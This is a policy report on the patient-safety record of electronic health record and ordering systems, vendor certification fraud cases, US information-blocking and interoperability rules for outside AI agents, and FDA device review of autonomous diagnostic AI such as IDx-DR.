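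The Pittsburgh figures come from Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*. The hospital introduced the system everywhere within six days. Of the 548 transferred children who arrived in the next five months, 36 died. At the earlier death rate, about 15 would have died. After adjusting for other differences between the children, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The five months ran through the winter, when more children might die anyway, but The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) reports that the increase also appeared when the researchers compared matching five-month periods.

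Delay is the most likely cause. Doctors in Pittsburgh used to write orders while a child was still on the way, but the new system didn't accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, described other delays in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). An order that took seconds on paper could take 10 to 20 clicks, and a doctor could not add another order while the pharmacist was working on the first. Nurses could no longer take drugs from a cabinet near the bed before someone had entered the order.

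The software was not the only cause. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* that the hospital had also started dispensing medicines from a central pharmacy and changed staff roles. The original study cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the computer system. It also covers only transferred children, the patients most likely to suffer from a delay of minutes.

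Stanford's managers knew about the Pittsburgh study, which appeared a month before their project began, and they included the hospital's death rate among the figures that its board monitored. Christopher Longhurst, who led the Stanford study, said in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010) that the hospital spent 18 months planning and redesigning its work. Before the launch, staff ran the computer system alongside the paper one to test whether it would work on a real ward.

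The fall in deaths at Stanford is weaker evidence than the rise in Pittsburgh. Its confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 40%, and Friedman (2010) quotes Longhurst as saying that the hospital was also changing its intensive-care staffing and introducing emergency response teams. In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst said that harm from medication, which hospitals usually buy such a system to reduce, had not changed significantly, but that the time from an urgent order to the drug, scan or laboratory result had improved. If that is right, the same product helped children at Stanford by speeding up treatment and hurt them in Pittsburgh by slowing it down.

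Pittsburgh was trying to become one of the first American children's hospitals to order everything by computer, so it had few others to learn from. Neither the length of the switchover nor federal pressure explains the difference between the two hospitals, because Stanford also went live all at once and both started before Congress created the subsidies.

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system after Pittsburgh. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in the hospital's intensive care unit over 13 months. Leaders of the two hospitals had gone through Pittsburgh's problems together beforehand. Seattle then prepared standard order sets, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon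 and colleagues, 2006) cautions that the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies differ so much in design and implementation that they are almost impossible to compare, but agrees that results often depend more on the organisation than on the technology.

### Dangerous orders that got through

A more direct way to check an ordering system is to enter a dangerous order and see how the system responds. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that campaigns for hospital safety, offers hospitals such a test. A hospital enters invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into its own working EHR. A clinician then orders drugs for them, including some that could seriously harm them, and notes whether the system warns about each order or blocks it. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes some harmless orders, so that a hospital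 cannot score well with a system that warns about or blocks everything.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results of 2,314 hospitals. The average hospital's system caught 53.9% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018, so after a decade of rapid adoption about one in three still went through without a warning.

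| Type of check | Caught in 2009 | Caught in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and daily doses | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug allergy | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812, so the averages for the two years cover different groups of hospitals. The early volunteers probably cared more than most about safety. If the hospitals that joined later were weaker, individual hospitals improved more than the averages did. Hospitals that never took the test might score lower than any of these figures.

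Buying a better product would have solved only part of the problem. Average scores ranged from 53.4% to 67.4% across vendors, but the choice of vendor explained only about 10% of the variation between hospitals. Each of the nine leading products had a perfect score in at least one hospital. When hospitals install an EHR, they adjust thousands of settings and decide which warnings to switch on, so the same certified product can protect patients much better in one hospital than in another.

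A careful hospital can still score low. Stanford deliberately sent drug-interaction warnings to pharmacists instead of doctors, because doctors who see too many warnings stop reading them. That choice would lower its score on the test. Classen and colleagues reply that the test orders are based on real patients, many of whom were harmed even though a pharmacist had checked the prescription. They also cite an earlier study in which every five-point rise in a hospital's score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions.

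*Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up that used test results from 2017 and 2018, so it does not extend the trend. It compared the scores of 112 hospitals with staff ratings of the software. Hospitals with better scores also had more satisfied users. Safer software therefore also seems to be easier to use, which is consistent with Pittsburgh's 10 to 20 clicks.

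### Two vendors that cheated

Certification should have protected patients while health records were being adopted quickly. The federal test checked, among other things, whether a product could handle standardised drug codes. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, allegedly passed by typing the 16 codes used in the test directly into its software, which could not retrieve codes from a complete database. The government also alleged that in certain situations the software failed to check reliably for drug interactions or to record orders for scans.

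eClinicalWorks and several of its employees settled in 2017, with no finding of liability. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the lawsuit that exposed the alleged fraud, which the certifying body had not discovered. He received about $30 million. The settlement required the company to hire an outside organisation to oversee its software quality, warn customers promptly about safety problems and give them updated versions for free.

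The case against Practice Fusion shows a different weakness. The company gave doctors its EHR for free and made money by charging drug companies to build alerts into it. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker to influence prescribing. The opioid maker paid nearly $1 million, and its marketing department helped design the alert.

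According to the Department of Justice's criminal charge, *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), the alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain and then draw up a treatment plan from a menu. The menu listed extended-release opioids, which carry a higher risk of overdose, as equal alternatives to physiotherapy and ordinary painkillers. Federal guidelines published a few months before the launch advised against starting patients on these drugs. Staff at both companies had read the guidelines but left them out of the alert. The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times.

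Prosecutors alleged that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions for extended-release opioids. They based this on the higher prescribing rate among doctors who received the alerts, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how similar those doctors were to the rest. They did not estimate how many patients became addicted or died.

Practice Fusion also settled allegations that it had obtained certification falsely, but these concerned the export of patient data and the use of standard medical terms. The opioid alert would still have run if the company had passed those tests honestly, because it worked as its designers intended. Certification mattered more as a basis for punishment. Public money depended on a valid certificate, so a vendor that lied to get one was liable for the false claims its customers then made. That liability may have deterred other vendors, but it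 was enforced after patients had already received the prescriptions.

### Speed, design or learning

The national studies show no rise in deaths during the rush to adopt health records. But none of them compares hospitals that hurried to meet a payment deadline with similar hospitals that took longer, so they could have missed moderate harm from rushing.

Some harm did come from staff learning a new system, and it seems to have been brief. Longhurst says Pittsburgh's extra deaths all fell in the first three months. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of hospitals that replaced an existing system, describes a similar period at one academic health system, where reports about the safety of children's medicines rose fivefold and returned to normal three months later. Staff may simply report more when a system is new. A study of Medicare patients in the same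 review found no link between switching systems and harmful events.

Seattle and Stanford avoided the rise in deaths, so not every hospital had to learn from harm to its own patients. Waiting helped them only because Pittsburgh had used the system and published what went wrong. If all three had waited five years, they would probably have discovered much less about orders for children who had not yet arrived. Safety came from use at one hospital and delay at the others, which combines the kind of learning Gans assumes with the kind Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

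If the subsidies caused deaths, the most plausible reason is that thousands of hospitals installed software at once, so few could learn from earlier adopters. Longhurst warned in 2010 that if only 10% of hospitals had computerised ordering, there would not be enough experienced people to install it in the other 90% simultaneously, and that the federal payments rewarded installing it quickly over installing it properly. The warning makes sense, but the mortality studies do not test it.

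The strongest evidence points to poor design, including how hospitals set up the software they bought. Poor design accounts for most of the delays in Pittsburgh, and it outlasted any learning period. In 2018, when most hospitals had used their systems for years, the systems still missed a third of the dangerous orders. Carcillo wanted outside quality control for such software, as there is for medicines. Classen and colleagues suggest that hospitals repeat the simulated-order test every year and after each upgrade, and that payment schemes take the scores into account. Most hospitals finish the test in two to three hours, so making it a condition of the subsidies would hardly have slowed the rollout.

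## Interoperability rules and an agent's access to patient records

The federal subsidies put patient records into electronic form, but the systems hospitals bought exchanged data poorly. This is a problem for autonomous agents, which often come from companies outside the hospital. An agent that manages blood-pressure medicines, for example, needs the patient's current prescriptions, latest kidney test and recent readings to work out a dose. Without the record, it depends on what the patient remembers. It then has to enter the new order where a doctor and a pharmacist will see it.

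The hospital or practice holds the patient's record and decides, within privacy law, who may see it, while the EHR vendor builds the connection that outside software uses. Vendors also sell their own predictive tools, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, so a vendor may be setting the terms on which a competitor connects.

### What Congress required in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned information blocking. *Enforcement Alert*, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), defines this as conduct likely to prevent, hinder or strongly discourage people from obtaining, sharing or using electronic health information. The definition excludes conduct that a law requires or an official exception covers. ONC is the federal office that runs electronic health record (EHR) certification and writes the exceptions.

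The ban on information blocking applies to health care providers, developers of certified software and health information networks. A provider breaks the law only if it knows that its practice is unreasonable. A developer or network breaks it if it knew or should have known that its practice was likely to interfere with access. A company that makes only uncertified software is generally outside the ban.

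The Act also requires certified EHR software to offer an open application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to request data from another. The API must be built on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides the record into small units with a fixed layout, such as one prescription or one test result. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Implementation and Reporting Timelines* (2023) notes that developers had until the end of 2024 to publish the web addresses of their customers' FHIR interfaces. A company can therefore write its agent once and connect it to hospitals that use different products.

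The required interface mainly lets software read patient records. ONC's latest rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists moving "beyond read-only interactions" as a future goal. An agent can look up a prescription through the interface, but its maker cannot count on the agent being able to enter one.

The Act's third measure was a national exchange network, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). *HHS Finalizes HTI-2 Final Rule* (Animashaun, 2024) describes it as a framework through which providers, insurers and public health organisations share patients' information. An organisation joins through one of several approved networks, accepts common rules and can then request records from other members without signing a contract with each. TEFCA is useful when nobody knows which hospitals have treated a patient. Its traffic has grown quickly, and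 in June 2026 ONC awarded a new contract to oversee compliance with its rules (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*).

### One request from an outside agent

Suppose that a patient signs up for the blood-pressure agent and wants it to use the record at a local hospital. A typical request would go as follows:

1. The company registers its software with the hospital's EHR vendor and finds the hospital's FHIR address in the vendor's published list.
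2. The patient signs in on the hospital's own page and approves the kinds of data that the agent may read.
3. The hospital's server issues a digital key that works only for those kinds of data.
4. The agent sends the key with a request for prescriptions, test results and blood-pressure readings, and the server returns them.

A hospital or vendor that meets the conditions of an exception can lawfully refuse or limit the request. A 2024 rule describes the exceptions as "reasonable and necessary activities" (Federal Register, 2024). Ten of them could affect this agent.

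| Exception | When the holder may refuse or limit access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Sharing would create a risk of harm | Another patient's test results are in the file by mistake |
| Privacy | A legal precondition is missing, or the patient asked for privacy | The patient has not completed the consent step |
| Security | A specific security risk justifies it, under a policy that treats requesters alike | The company leaves its digital keys unprotected |
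| Infeasibility | The holder cannot comply, or the request meets one of several listed conditions | A flood has shut down the hospital's servers |
| Health IT performance | The system needs maintenance, or outside software is slowing it down | The agent sends thousands of requests a minute |
| Protecting care access | Sharing could expose someone to legal action over lawful reproductive care | The list of medicines includes an abortion drug |
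| Manner | The holder cannot provide the data in the way requested, or cannot agree terms, and offers another way | The hospital offers FHIR instead of a direct link to its database |
| Fees | The requester will not pay a permitted fee | The company wants a custom-built connection for free |
| Licensing | The requester will not accept a licence on reasonable terms | The agent needs the vendor's patented technology |
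| TEFCA manner | Both sides belong to TEFCA, and the holder prefers to use it | The company asks for a separate file transfer |

ONC's *HTI-3 Final Rule* revised the privacy and infeasibility exceptions and added the one for reproductive care. According to HIMSS's *HTI-2 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, the TEFCA exception applies only if the requester can get the data through TEFCA and the fees and licence terms meet set requirements. It also does not apply to requests made through FHIR, so the hospital could not use it to divert the blood-pressure agent's request. The hospital also may not charge a fee for electronic access by a patient or someone the patient has designated.

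Reading one consenting patient's data should therefore be fairly easy for a well-run company, but changing the record is harder. One condition of the infeasibility exception covers third parties that want to modify the data. Under it, a hospital could refuse to let an agent enter a new dose, for example, without showing that the change would be dangerous. The condition does not apply when a provider asks its own contractor, such as its EHR vendor, to allow the change, so an agent that a hospital hires has a stronger legal position than one that a patient hires.

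Another condition makes it easier to refuse new kinds of software. A holder may refuse a request if it has failed to agree with the requester on a method, has offered at least two alternatives, and does not already give the same access to a substantial number of similar requesters. The first company with a new type of agent has few similar requesters to point to.

If a refusal fits no exception, the authorities must still find that it was likely to interfere with access and that the holder had the required knowledge before they can treat it as unlawful. That inquiry may come too late for a start-up that needs the data this month.

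### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum penalties are large. Developers and networks that block information can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *Information Blocking*, a page by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says these penalties have applied since September 2023, and reductions in Medicare payments for providers since mid-2024. A hospital that blocks information can lose three quarters of the annual increase in its Medicare rates, the same penalty Congress had used to make hospitals adopt EHRs.

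Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said in February 2026 that there had been no enforcement actions since the Act passed. By then the government's portal had received more than 1,600 complaints, mostly from patients and their representatives. A complaint does not prove a violation, but a ban that had produced no penalties in nine years probably did little to deter a vendor with a commercial reason to refuse access.

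The health department made enforcement against information blocking a priority in September 2025. On 11 February 2026, ONC said it had begun sending letters to some EHR developers about potential information blocking and problems with their APIs. Healthcare Dive reports that a developer found to have blocked information could lose its certification. That may deter developers more than a fine, because their customers need certified software to avoid Medicare penalties.

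*Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, July 2026) reports ONC's finding that fewer companies may be impeding the flow of data, though some could be doing so frequently. The finding comes from health information exchanges, which are established organisations, so it may not reflect the experience of a new company with an agent.

### The disputes over Epic's records

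Epic, the largest vendor of hospital EHRs in the United States, has been in lawsuits on both sides of the question. In 2024 it stopped sending records to some customers of Particle Health, a company that collects records for other businesses. Epic said these customers had falsely claimed to be treating patients. Particle sued under antitrust law that September, alleging that Epic was using its control of records to hold back a competitor in software for insurers. Epic denied this. A federal judge allowed the main monopoly claims to proceed in September 2025.

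In 2026 Epic sued Health Gorilla, a health information network, over alleged misuse of medical records. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* lists the lawsuit and GuardDog Telehealth's admission in the case that it had shared records improperly. Health Gorilla has denied wrongdoing.

The admission shows that the danger Epic describes is real, but not that Epic was right to cut off Particle's customers. Both disputes depend on whether a requester is honest about its purpose. Exchange networks send records most readily for treatment, and a hospital that receives a request can rarely check whether the requester is treating the patient. An agent makes the problem larger because it can send requests for thousands of patients before anyone looks at one of them. But a vendor that is allowed to judge the purpose can also shut out a competitor and give privacy as the reason. It would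 be safest for somebody other than the vendor to verify requesters in advance, and the new TEFCA oversight contract may be a step towards that.

### The duty to describe predictive tools

While the Cures Act gave outside software access to patient records, ONC added requirements for AI tools inside the record software. Its HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, covered predictive tools in certified software, such as a sepsis alert or a score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital. From January 2025, developers had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including who built and paid for it, its intended patients, training data, known risks, test results and maintenance plan (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). People in the field call such a description a model card and often compare it to a nutrition label.

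Developers also had to manage the risks of each tool, whether or not the FDA regulated it as a medical device. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists validity, reliability, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy among the risks they had to consider.

All this made more work for developers, but it could save hospitals time, because staff could compare two sepsis alerts from their descriptions before testing either. In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!", but a year later ONC proposed to abolish those attributes.

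### What HTI-5 proposed and what survived

The HTI-5 proposal of December 2025 combined lighter certification with stricter rules on access. ONC proposed removing more than half of the certification criteria, saying they covered features already common in the market, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. It also proposed clarifying that the definitions of "access" and "use" cover automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems", according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

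| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria removed | 34 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria kept unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| Source attributes and risk management for predictive tools | Abolish | Abolished from 28 December 2026 |
| "Autonomous AI systems" in the definitions of access and use | Add | Deferred |
| Four exceptions or conditions that allow refusal | Remove or narrow | Deferred |
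| Estimated savings | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, describes the final HTI-5 rule as significantly scaled back. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* reports that ONC had proposed to drop, among other tests, those for multi-factor authentication, encryption on users' devices and audits of actions on health information. The final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. These requirements matter more once agents use patient records, because a hospital needs a reliable log to find out what an agent read or changed.

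The savings estimate is less impressive than it looks because it assumes that savings of $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027, will continue forever. Discounted at 7%, they total about $1.54 billion, roughly half of which comes from savings after 2036. The proposal's total was almost the same, even though it would have removed 20 more criteria. ONC expected the proposal to save $650 million in its first five years, or $130 million a year. Either the retained criteria cost developers little, or the two estimates use different methods.

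The deferred changes would have helped outside agents more than anything in the final rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary of the proposal, says the office suspected EHR developers and others of misusing the exceptions to keep data from competitors. The office proposed to remove the condition on third parties that want to modify records, remove or revise the condition that applies when parties fail to agree on a method, and abolish the TEFCA exception. It also wanted to state that the manner exception does not protect a holder's contracts if they have unconscionable terms or above-market prices.

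Comments on these changes followed commercial interests. Innovaccer, which combines health data from many sources, supported the new definitions, and its *HTI-5 and the Future of Health Data Infrastructure* warned ONC against retreating under pressure from vendors that profit from controlling access. The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), had objected to the proposed changes and welcomed the deferral. Innovaccer would gain from access, but that does not make it wrong about who is blocking it.

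The existing ban may already cover agents. ONC presented the new wording as emphasizing what the definitions already include, and a vendor would take a legal risk by refusing a request merely because software had sent it. But a company that needs access would now have to argue the point without explicit wording in the regulation, and the hospital can still stop a patient's agent from changing the record. This uncertainty also slows deployment, mainly for companies that can't afford a long dispute.

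These rules have therefore both sped up and slowed down the deployment of agents. Without the Cures Act, a company would have to negotiate a connection with every vendor. However, the exceptions let record holders refuse some of the access that an autonomous agent needs most. The final HTI-5 rule reduced the burden on developers of certified software, including for their own AI tools, without widening access for outsiders. ONC expects lower costs to bring more competitors into the market for certified software, which might help outsiders later.

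### Who checks the tools now

ONC gave four reasons for ending the disclosure duty: most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information, the expected benefits had not appeared, technology companies outside certification had no such duty, and removing it would encourage innovation. The California Department of Justice (2026) set out and disputed these reasons in a letter on behalf of the state's attorney general.

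The first reason has some force. ONC said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at a source attribute. However, it made this argument less than a year after the duty began, and hospital staff may use source attributes without anyone publishing evidence of it. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the staff who choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software. The Regulatory Review makes the same argument. The committee that decides whether to switch on a sepsis alert needs to know where its training data came from, even though a nurse using the alert does not.

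A California inquiry that began in 2022 offers evidence that hospitals need the information. Many hospitals told the state that they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they had little insight into how the vendors built them. Because the inquiry began before the disclosure duty existed, it cannot show that model cards met this need. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, though members of such a group are likely to hold that view. The coalition's use of model cards in 36 health systems is somewhat better evidence of demand.

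The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable. If only certified developers had to publish training data and test results, a hospital could buy a similar tool without a model card from an uncertified developer, and the requirement would shift business to less regulated sellers. California replied that nearly all hospitals use certified software, so its standards influence the whole industry. On innovation, neither side measured how many tools the requirement had delayed. California argued that buyers adopt AI faster when they trust it, which is plausible but also unmeasured.

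ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Many decision-support tools are outside the FDA's device review, so the discrimination rule is the only federal protection left for them. It requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, which is harder if the vendor no longer has to list a tool's inputs.

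ONC's estimate counts developers' savings, but hospitals may spend part of that amount on their own checks. Divided among the roughly 4,600 hospitals that earned Medicare's first-stage payments for using EHRs, $108.1 million comes to about $23,000 each. If ending the duty costs the average hospital more than that each year in staff time, lawyers and consultants, it cancels the savings from the entire rule. A single analyst who spends a few months a year questioning vendors could cost as much. A hospital that does no extra checking avoids the expense, but its patients bear more of the risk.

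Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, require them again with every update, and monitor the tools. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that depends on one vendor has much less bargaining power and may have nobody to review the attributes. The Regulatory Review proposed that developers instead publish the attributes in machine-readable form, with a new version for each update, so that every hospital could check them automatically.

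Hospitals would still have had to test tools locally even with a perfect model card, because a sepsis alert, like an ordering system, can work well in one hospital and poorly in another. But a hospital that knows a tool's training data and past failures knows what to test first. From 28 December, hospitals will have to get that information from vendors by contract or find the weaknesses themselves.

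## FDA review of AI that diagnoses or treats without a clinician

When ONC abolished the requirement to describe predictive tools, it said the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA. But the FDA can review only software that the law treats as a medical device, and a maker can often stay outside that category by having a clinician decide whether to follow the software's recommendations. An autonomous agent that diagnoses or treats disease has no such clinician, so it usually needs device review.

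### When software counts as a medical device

A product's intended use determines whether it is a device, so software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease generally qualifies, whatever technology it runs on. The 2016 Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists these as administrative software, patient record systems, programs that only store or display certain data, and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

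A device's risk class largely determines its route to market. Most AI devices are in Class II (moderate risk) and use the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and later products can cite that device as their precedent. Class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

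The FDA's list of authorized AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Because AI products change often, Congress began letting manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their applications in 2022. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission.

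The Cures Act also exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the conditions. The software must meet all four:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors;
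- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its enforcement of the third condition. It had previously treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now does not regulate such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that these products still fail the third condition and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate them. A future FDA could therefore reverse the policy without asking Congress.

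In the FDA's current examples, software that drafts the summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's findings, including a specific diagnosis, can be exempt from device regulation if a professional is expected to review, revise and finalize the summary (quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*). Software that estimates future heart risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can also be exempt, but Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that predicting an imminent event would make it a device.

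The FDA also widened its policy on wellness products that month. A wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin can now avoid review if, among other conditions, its readings are used only for wellness, pose no safety risk and do not replace an authorized device, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). The National Law Review reports that six months earlier, the agency had sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter for marketing a blood pressure feature without clearance.

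### What a maker gains by keeping a clinician

How an AI system is classified depends heavily on who receives its output, as the blood-pressure agent that asked for a hospital's records shows. The classifications below apply the published conditions and are not FDA decisions.

| Version of the software | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Shows a doctor several suitable doses, with the guideline and test results behind them | Exempt |
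| Shows a doctor the only appropriate dose, with the same reasons | A device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Tells the patient which dose to take | A device |
| Changes the prescription itself | A device |
| Analyses a scan and gives a doctor its findings | A device, because it analyses an image |

All but the last version could run on the same model and calculate the same dose. The first two reach the market without an FDA application, so a start-up short of money has a strong reason to add a doctor. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most tools on the market that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." She said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

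The exemption depends on whether the maker intends doctors to be able to review the reasons for the software's recommendations, not on whether they do. If a doctor approves every dose without looking, the software is in effect treating patients by itself, and the FDA has never tested it. Patients could then be less protected than if the maker had applied for authorization of an autonomous version. It is unclear how often this happens, because makers of exempt software do not have to report to the FDA as device makers do.

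### IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic system

The company behind IDx-DR took the harder route early. Its software checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* describes IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. A staff member in an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. The system is autonomous because no doctor interprets the photographs, but it isn't an agent because it performs only a single step.

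Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the main trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no eye imaging experience and received only brief training. For comparison, specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, which an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded.

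The analysis covered 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software caught 173 of them and missed 25, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 others and wrongly referred 65, a specificity of 89.5%. After the researchers corrected for having recruited extra high-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%, but the confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%, so the true value could be below the target.

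In a clinic where 10% of diabetic patients have the disease, testing 1,000 patients at the corrected rates would find 87 of the 100 cases, miss 13 and send 84 people to a specialist unnecessarily. The benefit depends on how many patients would have seen a specialist without the test. If only half would have, even a perfect specialist would have found just 50 cases.

The FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018 through the De Novo route, about three months after the company's formal request. That opened the easier 510(k) route to competing systems, and the FDA cleared one, EyeArt, in 2020.

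### Whether approval or payment set the pace

Doctors could use IDx-DR from 2018 but had no billing code made for it. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that doctors use to bill insurers. Its code for automated retinal diagnosis, 92229, took effect in January 2021, and a year later Medicare set a national price of about $45.

For a study in *NEJM AI*, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found about 15,000 under that code, which covers IDx-DR and its competitors. That is roughly 6,000 a year since the code began, or about one for every 5,000 of the nearly 30 million Americans diagnosed with diabetes. The database does not include every insurer, and some clinics test without billing. But even if it missed nine tests in ten, only about one diabetic patient in 500 would have had the test each year.

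Approval was the rate limiter until April 2018, because the company could not lawfully sell the product before then. Payment was probably the limiter for the next three years, but claims data cannot confirm this because there was no billing code for the test during that time. Use was still very low after 2021, when the product had both approval and a code, so something else must have held it back.

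One possible explanation is the cost to the clinic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera costs $15,000 and that the clinic keeps $20 of each $45 payment after paying the software company and its own staff. It would need 750 tests to recover the camera's price. A large practice might do that in two years, but one with 150 diabetic patients, each tested once a year, would need five. This explanation fits Wu and colleagues' finding that AI procedures in general were more common in richer and metropolitan areas and near academic hospitals. The places with the fewest specialists, where an autonomous test would help most, were therefore probably among the last to get one.

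### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

IDx-DR takes photographs as input and gives one of a few fixed answers, which makes it fairly easy to test. A generative system is harder to test because it can receive any question and answer it differently each time. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. FDA (2026) linked the paper to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring innovative medical products to market faster. According to the agency's page on the paper, it is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

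The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. It proposes four levels of independence: the software gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) include several of the agency's examples.

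| Task | What the software does | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Gives information | Low |
| Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs an action | High |
| Advising how to adjust long-acting insulin | Directs an action | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Higher |

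This approach is more graduated than the decision-support exemption. An agent with a harmless task could face lighter demands than a chatbot that only gives advice about insulin. The FDA would also look at what the software does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not lower the software's ranking. A conversation that moves from general information to instructions would count as directing an action. Software for patients might rank higher than software for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

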